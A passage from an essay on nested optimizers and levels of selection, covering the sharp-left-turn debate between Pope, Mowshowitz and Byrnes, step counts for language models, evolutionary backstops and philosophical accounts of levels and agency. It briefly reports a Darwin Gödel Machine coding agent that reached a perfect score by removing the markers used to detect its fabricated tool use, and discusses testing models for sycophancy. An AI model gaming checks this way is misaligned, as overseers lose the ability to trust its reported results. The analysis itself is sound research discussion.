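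A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.26 billion of them. Pope supposes that one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns passes to the next. If a brain update also holds as much information as an evolutionary step, culture advances about 126,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope rounds this to 100,000. In general, the advantage is

n × h × i,

where n is the number of inner steps per outer step, h is the share of learning that the next generation inherits, and i is the information in an inner step divided by the information in an outer one.

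Pope argues that AI companies don't waste learning in this way. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, and the model's weights keep what each step adds. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning uses 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner loop as on its outer one, but later researchers got similar performance with almost none of that inner computation. Companies start each new model from scratch, but this wastes little because each model uses far more computation than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used 11 per cent as much as the latest.

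A hidden inner optimizer like the one evolution produced should therefore be easy to spot. Pope suggests looking for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer optimizer does.

This count is a poor warning sign, as Pope's own arithmetic shows. Chimpanzee generations are about as long as human ones, so n should be similar for both species, but chimpanzees have had no cultural explosion. The two species differ mainly in h. A learner that took only 1.26 million steps but passed on a tenth of what it learned would have the same advantage over its outer optimizer as humans do in Pope's calculation.

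### Why billions?

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks an inner learner could cause trouble just by being better at the relevant task. He also doubts that supervision by the outer optimizer would prevent this. Reproductive fitness still limits culture, because cultures whose members have few children tend to shrink. This kept monastic communities small in the past, but Mowshowitz thinks the limit works less well now that culture changes quickly relative to a human life. His argument depends on speed but doesn't require a particular ratio of fast to slow steps.

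Pope's conditions apply only to a sharp left turn with the same cause as the human one, so other dangers don't refute his argument. For the same reason, a system that passes his test could still be dangerous in other ways.

Mowshowitz and Pope also disagree about whether the human case is evidence at all. Mowshowitz argues that we would be reassured if human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness, so the actual history should worry us at least a little. Pope replies that cultural inheritance would have produced the jump in human abilities whether or not inner learners generally leap ahead, so the jump isn't evidence for or against such a tendency.

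The strength of this reply depends on how sure we are of Pope's explanation. Suppose the jump was certain if either his explanation or the general tendency is right, and had a 10 per cent chance otherwise. The jump then multiplies the odds of a general tendency by only 1.1 if we are 90 per cent sure of his explanation, and by 1.8 if we are 50 per cent sure. Other animals also pass on learning through imitation and teaching, which gives us some reason to doubt his explanation. A particular invention, such as symbolic language, may have mattered more than a general increase in how much learning was passed on.

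### Engineers in the place of evolution

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already criticized the analogy on different grounds in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He compares the genome to the code that trains a model, learning within a lifetime to the training run, and an adult to the trained model, so engineers take the place of evolution. HobbyLM, the small language model described earlier, processed about 40 billion tokens in 38,147 weight updates. If its engineer revised the code once after the run, the ratio would be about 40 billion to one in tokens or 38,147 to one in updates. Neither ratio would be evidence of a hidden optimizer, because the fast process is the training run itself.

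Byrnes argues that a slow outer loop gets too little information to design a learner from scratch. Suppose each candidate has to learn for a month before anyone can judge it. Testing one at a time for ten years gives 120 results. If each result shows only which of two designs is better, the search gains at most 120 bits, which could tune a few settings but probably couldn't produce a new learning algorithm. A wide gap in speed therefore limits what the slow level can contribute. Byrnes also compares the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte, with the neocortex, which has more than 100 trillion synapses. He concludes that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives, though he notes that the number of synapses is only a rough guide to how much a brain stores.

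In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model for AI development but thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete, because lasting progress requires people to select good ideas and keep building on them as well as pass them on. He imagines a designer called Ev, who gives humans drives such as hunger, leaves for 100,000 years, and returns to find ice cream and hormonal contraception. Ev makes no corrections while she is away, so the ratio of human steps to hers is already infinite on the first day, but the surprises come later, from what people accumulate.

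Byrnes judged in January 2025 that public AI models could not yet select and accumulate ideas to any significant degree. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow in September 2026. According to OpenAI, the agents shared findings, built on promising ones, and in about 88 hours reached a proposed proof that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They then spent 17 hours converting the proof into a computer-checkable form and verifying it. Mathematics suits this kind of work because a computer can check the result. Byrnes was more concerned with fields that have no such check.

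### Counting a language model's steps

Applying Pope's test to a language model requires a decision about what counts as a step. Suppose that:

- the model has 32 transformer blocks, and each weight update uses 128 texts of 128,000 tokens;
- after training, each copy generates 100 tokens a second, and a new model replaces it after six months;
- a version with test-time training takes a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens.

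During training, the whole text is available from the start, so the model can process all its tokens at once. In the forward pass, only the 32 blocks must run one after another. But when the model writes, each token depends on the previous ones.

After deployment, the weights don't change, so there are no slow steps to divide by and the ratio is infinite. The same is true of a pocket calculator, whose display changes while its circuits stay fixed. The ratio in the table is finite because it counts the arrival of the next model as one weight update.

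| Stage | What counts as a fast step | Fast steps per slow update |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Blocks that must run in sequence | 32 |
| Training | Tokens in one text | 128,000 |
| Training | Tokens in all 128 texts | 16.4 million |
| Training | Every block's computation for every token | 524 million |
| Deployment | Tokens before the context resets | 128,000 |
| Deployment | Tokens from one copy that keeps notes throughout | 1.6 billion |
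| Deployment | Tokens from a million copies | 1.6 quadrillion |
| Test-time training | Gradient steps in one text | 128 |
| Test-time training | Gradient steps in six months, if the changes last | 1.6 million |

One of these counts puts an ordinary model in training halfway to Pope's billion, and doubling the number of blocks would take it past that figure. Another gives a ratio of 32. Pope could rule out most of the rows because his test refers to parameters, not activations. The test-time training rows do count parameter updates, but at one gradient step every ten seconds, the adaptable weights would need 400 years to match the brain's 1.26 billion updates.

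The number of steps is also a poor measure of how closely the slow process supervises the fast one. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* discusses a program that learned the video game Pong. It made 20,000 decisions over 100 games before each weight update, and its only feedback was whether it won each game, which is at most one bit per 200 decisions. The language model in the table takes about 800 times as many steps per update, counting each token as a step, but it also gets much more feedback per step. In ordinary training, it is shown the correct next token after every prediction, which can be worth up to 16 bits if it chooses from 65,536 possible tokens.

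Inheritance also matters after deployment. A model that loses its context after every conversation is much like an animal without culture, because each new conversation starts from the same weights. Notes and shared findings let some of the learning survive without changing the weights, as they did for the Navier–Stokes agents. This weakens Pope's claim that AI has no large store of discarded learning to release. He could answer that the brain's learning process corresponds to gradient descent, and that learning in context is too limited to matter as much. Counting steps can't settle that, because it depends on how much the model learns at each step.

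### Does the slow level hold the true objective?

Gwern gives a different reason to care about the two speeds. He describes many systems as a fast inner process guided by a more convenient but possibly misleading score, and a slow outer process, guided by real results, that serves as a backstop if the inner one goes wrong. A company, for example, can use internal targets such as daily users, but it will eventually go bankrupt if it doesn't make money.

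DeepMind used this arrangement to train 30 agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake. Within each match, the agents learned from points for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could earn many of these points and still lose, so an outer loop replaced weak agents with altered copies of those that won more often. It also altered the internal rewards they learned from.

To work, a backstop needs accurate copying as well as slowness. Gwern notes that companies vary and fail but can't copy themselves accurately, so bankruptcy removes bad ones without reliably spreading the methods of good ones.

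Lo and Zhao offer a mathematical version of the backstop. In their model, each generation of a large population faces one of two conditions, say wet or dry. Individuals prepare for one of them, and only those who guess correctly have offspring. If the chance of wet is p and members of a lineage prepare for wet with probability f, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when f = p. A lineage that always prepared for the same condition would eventually die out. With any other f, the loss in expected logarithmic growth per generation is

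R_p(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

In Lo and Zhao's main example, the chance of wet rises permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has f = 0.6, and everyone else has f = 0.4. They compare three ways to adapt:

- **Darwinian:** each lineage keeps its f, and the better one spreads. The population's loss shrinks at the long-run rate 2R_0.6(0.4), or 0.16 per generation. The rarer the better lineage is at first, the longer this takes.
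- **Lamarckian:** the other lineage also closes a fraction λ of its gap in each generation and passes on the improvement. The rate is −2 log(1 − λ), or 0.21 when λ is 0.1.
- **Agent-directed:** before this learning, the other lineage tries n variants and keeps the best. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum ρ. With one variant and ρ = 0.5, the rate is 0.82.

Lo and Zhao prove that the three rates come in this order whenever λ is greater than 1 − e^(−R), where R is the initial loss R_0.6(0.4). In simulations, reducing the loss to 1 per cent of its starting value took an average of 145, 22 and 6.2 generations respectively.

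Extra variants add trials to each generation and always speed up adaptation, but when ρ is 0.5 the rate can never exceed 1.60, less than twice the rate with a single variant, however many variants there are.

Their last theorem concerns an evaluator with the wrong target. Search and learning then move the lineage towards that target just as quickly as they would have moved it towards the right one. Its true loss settles at R_0.6(target) instead of zero, and more search only gets it there sooner. The population as a whole still recovers, because the small lineage with f = 0.6 has more descendants and eventually takes over. The population's loss shrinks at a long-run rate of 2R_0.6(target). With one variant per generation, this gives:

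| Wrong target (right one is 0.6) | Rate of approach to wrong target | Rate of correction by selection | First rate divided by second | Generations until the right lineage is half the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20 | about 450 |
| 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.010 | 81 | about 1,800 |
| 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.0004 | 2,000 | about 44,000 |

Search, learning and selection each act once per generation, so a count of steps would give a ratio of 1 in every row. The large gaps in speed come from differences in how much each step achieves. These gaps widen as the evaluator improves, because selection acts weakly when the error is small.

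Selection here protects the population but not the misguided agents, which never learn that their target is wrong. It works only because some individuals had the right behaviour from the start and kept it. If everyone had followed the evaluator, selection would have had no right behaviour to spread.

The slow process has the true objective in this model because Lo and Zhao define the best behaviour as whatever makes a lineage grow fastest. If developers wanted an AI system to be honest, and dishonest versions spread faster, selection, the slow process, would have the wrong target. Checking a bad score less often doesn't make it more accurate. Lo and Zhao describe a coding agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that earned a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect when it had made up its use of a tool. An outer loop that relied on the same markers would have given that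 agent a high score however fast or slowly it ran.

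## Is the boundary a fact, a matter of degree or a convention?

The timescale proposal's fourth claim was that the boundary between levels exists regardless of who describes the system. Whether this is true depends on what kind of boundary it is. Some boundaries are sharp facts. An atom with six protons is carbon, one with seven is nitrogen, and nothing lies between them. Other boundaries are real but have no sharp edge. A mountain is there whether or not anyone looks at it, but no exact line separates its foot from the plain. A conventional boundary depends on a choice that no fact about the system settles. Some calendars start the day at midnight and others at sunset, and no study of the Earth's rotation would show that either is mistaken.

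We can tell these apart by considering two people who know everything about a system but put the boundary in different places. If the boundary is a sharp fact, at least one of them is wrong. If it is a matter of degree, neither need be wrong when they disagree only about borderline cases, but anyone who puts the boundary well outside the borderline region is wrong. If it is a convention, neither is wrong, however far apart their boundaries are.

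A boundary is often both a matter of degree and a convention. In Simon's building, the rooms gradually stop being separate units as δ, the rate at which heat crosses the wall between them, rises. If we require the fast rate to be at least 10 times the slow one, the rooms stop counting as units at δ ≈ 0.053, and if we require 20 times, they stop at δ ≈ 0.026. The gradual change is a fact about the building, but the required ratio is a convention, because nobody could discover a correct one.

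### A continuum can contain real boundaries

Because speeds vary continuously, it is tempting to conclude that any line between fast and slow is a convention. But a continuous scale can have features that nobody chose. Doekes and Hermsen (2024), in *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, simulated individuals on a plane that compete with those around them and can help their neighbours at a cost to their own reproduction. Nobody assigned them to groups, but they gathered into colonies about 8.4 units apart, where one unit is the typical range of help. For circles of any radius r, Doekes and Hermsen split the selection on altruism into selection within circles and selection among them:

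S = S_local(r) + S_interlocal(r).

Selection within circles worked against altruism up to a radius of about 4 units, roughly half the distance between colonies, but selection among the circles more than offset this. Because the radius could take any value, the researchers found the point where the direction of selection changed rather than choosing it. The figure is approximate, since a circle is only one way to define a neighbourhood and another shape might give a slightly different answer.

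Birch (2018), in *Kin selection, group selection, and the varieties of population structure*, argues that kin selection, which favours traits that help relatives, differs from group selection by degree in how populations are structured. He pictures the two as large, overlapping regions of a space. Some populations lie in the overlap, but that doesn't make classifying the rest a matter of choice.

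### Zebras, cells and herds

*Facts, Conventions, and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat, 2021) makes a case for convention that doesn't depend on continuity. In its example, zebras live in herds of eight. Each zebra has as many offspring as it has stripes, and its offspring inherit the same number of stripes. The zebras meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection: variation, differences in fitness, and heredity.

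The herds meet the conditions too. A herd that averages 2 stripes leaves enough zebras for 2 new herds, while one that averages 6.5 leaves enough for 6.5, and the new herds resemble the old ones. The cells also meet them, because all zebras have about the same number of cells, so a zebra with four offspring leaves four cells in the next generation for each of its own. We could even apply the conditions to half-zebras. If we rely only on the conditions, "selection acts on zebras" is no more correct than "selection acts on herds".

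Comparing speeds wouldn't help, because cells, zebras and herds all multiply by the same factor each generation. Bourrat's earlier argument about unequal measurement periods wouldn't help either, because the periods here are equal.

Bourrat presents this as a challenge and rejects the conventionalist conclusion. He argues that a genuine level consists of functional units, whose parts interact to make the whole more than an aggregate. Shuffling zebras among herds would leave each zebra with as many offspring as before, so the herds make no difference, but shuffling cells among zebras would destroy the stripes. Boucher (2023) also defends realism, arguing that there is always or nearly always an objective fact about which level selection acts at.

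Bourrat's criterion answers the challenge, but it supports a boundary that is a matter of degree better than a sharp one, because parts can interact strongly, weakly or hardly at all. Woodlice, for example, can huddle tightly, touch now and then, or live apart.

### Two descriptions of the same altruists

Another argument for convention starts from a mathematical equivalence. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2002), in *Individualist and Multi-level Perspectives on Selection in Structured Populations*, compare two ways to describe a group of n individuals, i of which are altruists. The first gives the expected number of offspring of each altruist, α_i, and of each other member, β_i. The second gives the group's total number of offspring, π_i, and the altruists' share of them, φ_i. We can calculate the second pair from the first,

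π_i = iα_i + (n − i)β_i,  φ_i = iα_i/π_i,

and the first from the second:

α_i = φ_iπ_i/i,  β_i = (1 − φ_i)π_i/(n − i).

In the earlier group of ten with eight altruists, altruists averaged 2.1 offspring and the others 2.6. The group therefore had 22 offspring, and altruists produced 76.4 per cent of them. Given the number of altruists and others in the group, one can calculate both averages from the total and the altruists' share.

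Kerr and Godfrey-Smith recommend switching between the two descriptions, because each makes some facts easier to see. They don't conclude that levels are conventional, and they deliberately leave open whether group selection is a causal force. Birch argues that equivalence between descriptions is compatible with a real distinction between processes. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* similarly argues that kin-based and group-based methods divide up the same natural selection differently, but that kin selection can occur without group selection.

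The equivalence also leaves out how groups form, which we need to know to predict evolution over several generations under either description. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith show why group formation matters with a simplified model of the fluke that makes ants climb grass. Three flukes enter a snail at random, each doubles, and one ant swallows all six. If any of the six are altruists, one altruist forms a cyst in the ant's brain and dies, and the other five reach a grazing mammal. If none are altruists, each fluke has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching the mammal.

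Suppose altruists are rare. If six random flukes entered the ant, an altruist would usually be the only altruist there and would die, so altruism couldn't spread. Because the flukes double in the snail, an altruist always has a copy with it. One of the two dies, so each has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, which is much better than 10 per cent. The doubling has this effect whether we assign success to flukes or to groups of flukes.

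Some populations may not permit both descriptions. In *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, Godfrey-Smith (2006) argues that when individuals affect only their neighbours and form no distinct groups, we can't properly describe the population in multilevel terms, even though altruism can still evolve.

### Which clock?

Which component is slowest may depend on how we measure speed. Suppose a program reads 100 tokens a second and rates how formal the text is by adding three stored numbers, a, b and c. When the text changes from a chat to a contract, each number moves towards a new value, which is 1 point away for a, 20 for b and 2 for c.

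| Component | Tokens between updates | Share of remaining distance covered per update | Change in rating in the first second | Time to cover 90 per cent of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 per cent | 0.63 points | 2.3 seconds |
| b | 10 | 2 per cent | 3.7 points | 11.4 seconds |
| c | 50 | 75 per cent | 1.9 points | 1.0 second |

Measured by updates per token, a is the fastest and c the slowest. By change in the program's behaviour per second, b is the fastest and a the slowest. By settling time, c is the fastest and b the slowest. Someone who always puts the slowest component on the outer level could therefore put any of the three there, depending on the measure.

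Every figure in the table is a fact about the program reading these texts. We choose which clock to use, but the question we are asking often settles that choice. We need settling times to apply Tikhonov's theorem, and update frequencies to work out how much computing the program needs. Change in behaviour is the right measure for someone who wants to know what will affect the ratings soonest, though it also depends on the text, since a different change of topic might move *a* the most.

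This program has no nested levels, because none of the three numbers affects the others. Each would change just as it does now if we deleted the other two. A ranking by speed can therefore be factual without being a ranking of levels.

### Boundaries as real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. One example is an image of 900 dots that form black and white bars, with some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1 per cent of the dots are wrong, an efficient list of the errors takes about 73 bits, plus a few more for the rule that produces the bars. If 25 per cent are wrong, the list takes about 730 bits, and if half are wrong, the rule saves nothing. The bars fade gradually as errors increase, but they are still real in the clearer images.

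By the same standard, a boundary between levels is real if treating the levels separately makes prediction simpler without making it much worse. For a deployed language model, we can state the weights once and use them for every prompt. For the learner and its receding target, we replaced two coupled equations with a single slow one, which became less accurate as ε grew. The boundary between learner and target fades gradually, much as the bars do, even though the rates of the learner and target merge abruptly at a larger ε.

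Dennett accepts that two different patterns in the same data can be equally real. Two people might interpret a woman's beliefs differently, sometimes disagree about what she will do next, and still predict her behaviour equally well overall. He thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation is right, so the choice is up to the observer.

Something similar can happen with levels. In the earlier chain of four memory blocks, each block updates a quarter as often as the one before it, so dividing the chain into exactly two levels means choosing among three equally wide gaps. Unless one choice predicts the system better, the choice of where to divide the chain is a convention, though the order of the blocks' update frequencies is not.

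### Freezing one process at a time

An experiment can reveal more than a description can. When Doekes and Hermsen shuffled their individuals' positions at every step, altruism didn't evolve at all, so the spatial pattern was essential to it. For nested optimizers, we can try two interventions:

1. Freeze the slow component and see whether the fast one still adapts.
2. Freeze the fast component and see whether the slow one still improves anything.

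If the fast component still adapts in the first test, it is an adaptive process in its own right. If the slow component produces no improvement in the second test, it works only through the fast one, which is the clearest form of nesting.

Deploying a language model amounts to running the first test, since the weights are frozen and the model still adapts to its prompt. The second test is uninformative for a deployed model, because frozen weights can't improve whatever the activations do. During training, however, we could run the second test by hiding all the earlier text from the model whenever it predicts a token. The model could then learn nothing in context, but it could still learn from training which tokens are common. Training therefore works partly through in-context learning and partly without it. In deployment, the line between the changing activations and the fixed weights is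 sharp, but only the activations are still adapting.

Hypergradient descent tunes a learner's step size α at every step, so α and the learner's weight θ update equally often. In the earlier example, the loss was θ²/2, θ started at 10 and α at 0.1. If we freeze α, θ still moves a tenth of the remaining distance to zero at each step. If we freeze θ, every gradient is 10, so the rule keeps raising α by 0.01 while the loss stays at 50. After 191 steps α is 2.01, and a step of that size would take θ from 10 to −10.1, further from the minimum than it started. Tuning α therefore lowers the loss only if θ also updates, whereas updating θ lowers it even when α is fixed. By these tests, the tuning is the outer process, which we could not have determined from update frequency.

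By contrast, if each of the four memory blocks learns directly from the text, the faster blocks can adapt and the slower ones can store useful information even when the others are frozen. They work side by side, and the tests give no reason to group them into two levels.

If a slow process also sets a fast block's starting values, we have to ask what it improves. Tandon and colleagues compared two small models in a way that came close to our second test. The model trained without fast updates still learned to predict text but gained little from fast updates later. The slow process could improve predictions with the fast process frozen, but it could improve how well the fast process learned only while that process was running.

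The tests are limited because their results depend on how long the freeze lasts, just as Weinberger found that a variable can be an outside cause over one period but not another. They also need components that we can hold fixed separately, but we can't freeze all the members of a group and leave the group free to change. Anderson (2018) argues in *Limits of Causal Modeling* that the standard tools for modelling causes can lead to problems with multilevel selection.

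The boundary between levels is therefore partly a fact, partly a matter of degree and partly a convention. An experiment can establish as a fact which process works through which. Their separation in time is a matter of degree. How wide a gap must be to count is a convention, as is where to divide an evenly spaced series of timescales.

### Agents and frames

The boundary between an agent and the process that selected it depends on more choices. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that we can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of commitments that we make beforehand. They start from a common definition with four conditions, and argue that each requires a choice:

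- **An agent has a boundary.** When a person uses a stick to feel the way, we can include the stick or leave it out.
- **It is the source of its actions.** The answer can depend on which variables we put in our causal model.
- **It has goals.** We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees wants 20 degrees. A goal that values every outcome equally is consistent with any behaviour at all.
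- **It adapts.** A fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

The last choice is why the earlier conclusion about a language model with fixed weights depended on whether we looked at single button presses or a whole run.

One reply is that an answer can be relative to a frame and still be a fact. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres an hour on a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the ground, and both figures are correct. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but also suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain. If some frames predict or explain better than others, the choice is not arbitrary. They acknowledge having no formal proof of their claim.

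A weakness of this reply is that we can convert one speed into the other, but no formula converts "the thermostat is an agent" into "it is not". Dennett makes a similar point about the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Switching scales never changes how warm we expect tomorrow to be, but switching interpretations can change what we expect the person to do.

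Dennett's own criterion gives a better reason to think agency can be a fact. He describes the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. To predict its next move from the rule alone, we would have to track a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. If we treat it as a player trying to win, we only need to look for a good move. This shortcut would fail for almost any other arrangement of the cells, so its success depends on the system as well as on us.

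We have to choose an account of agency before we can draw this boundary, because the two freezing tests don't locate it. They showed clearly that the tuning of α works through θ, but nothing about either calls for an explanation in terms of goals. Natural selection is a device on Orseau and colleagues' account and an agent on Kenton and colleagues'. More facts about wasps wouldn't settle the matter, because people who hold different accounts can agree on everything the wasps do. This part of the boundary is conventional, unless someone can show that one account explains more than the other.

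Once we have chosen an account and a frame, much of the rest is factual. Kenton and colleagues ask what a system would do if its actions had different effects, and we can often find that out by experiment. Orseau and colleagues' method gives odds, which shift gradually as evidence comes in.

Experiments can also narrow down which goal a system has. Suppose "it is trying to be correct" and "it is trying to please the user" fit a language model's answers equally well. A researcher could give the model questions for which the user would prefer a wrong answer. If it still answers correctly, the first description predicts its behavior better. The choice between the descriptions would be a matter of convention only if they predicted equally well across all such tests.
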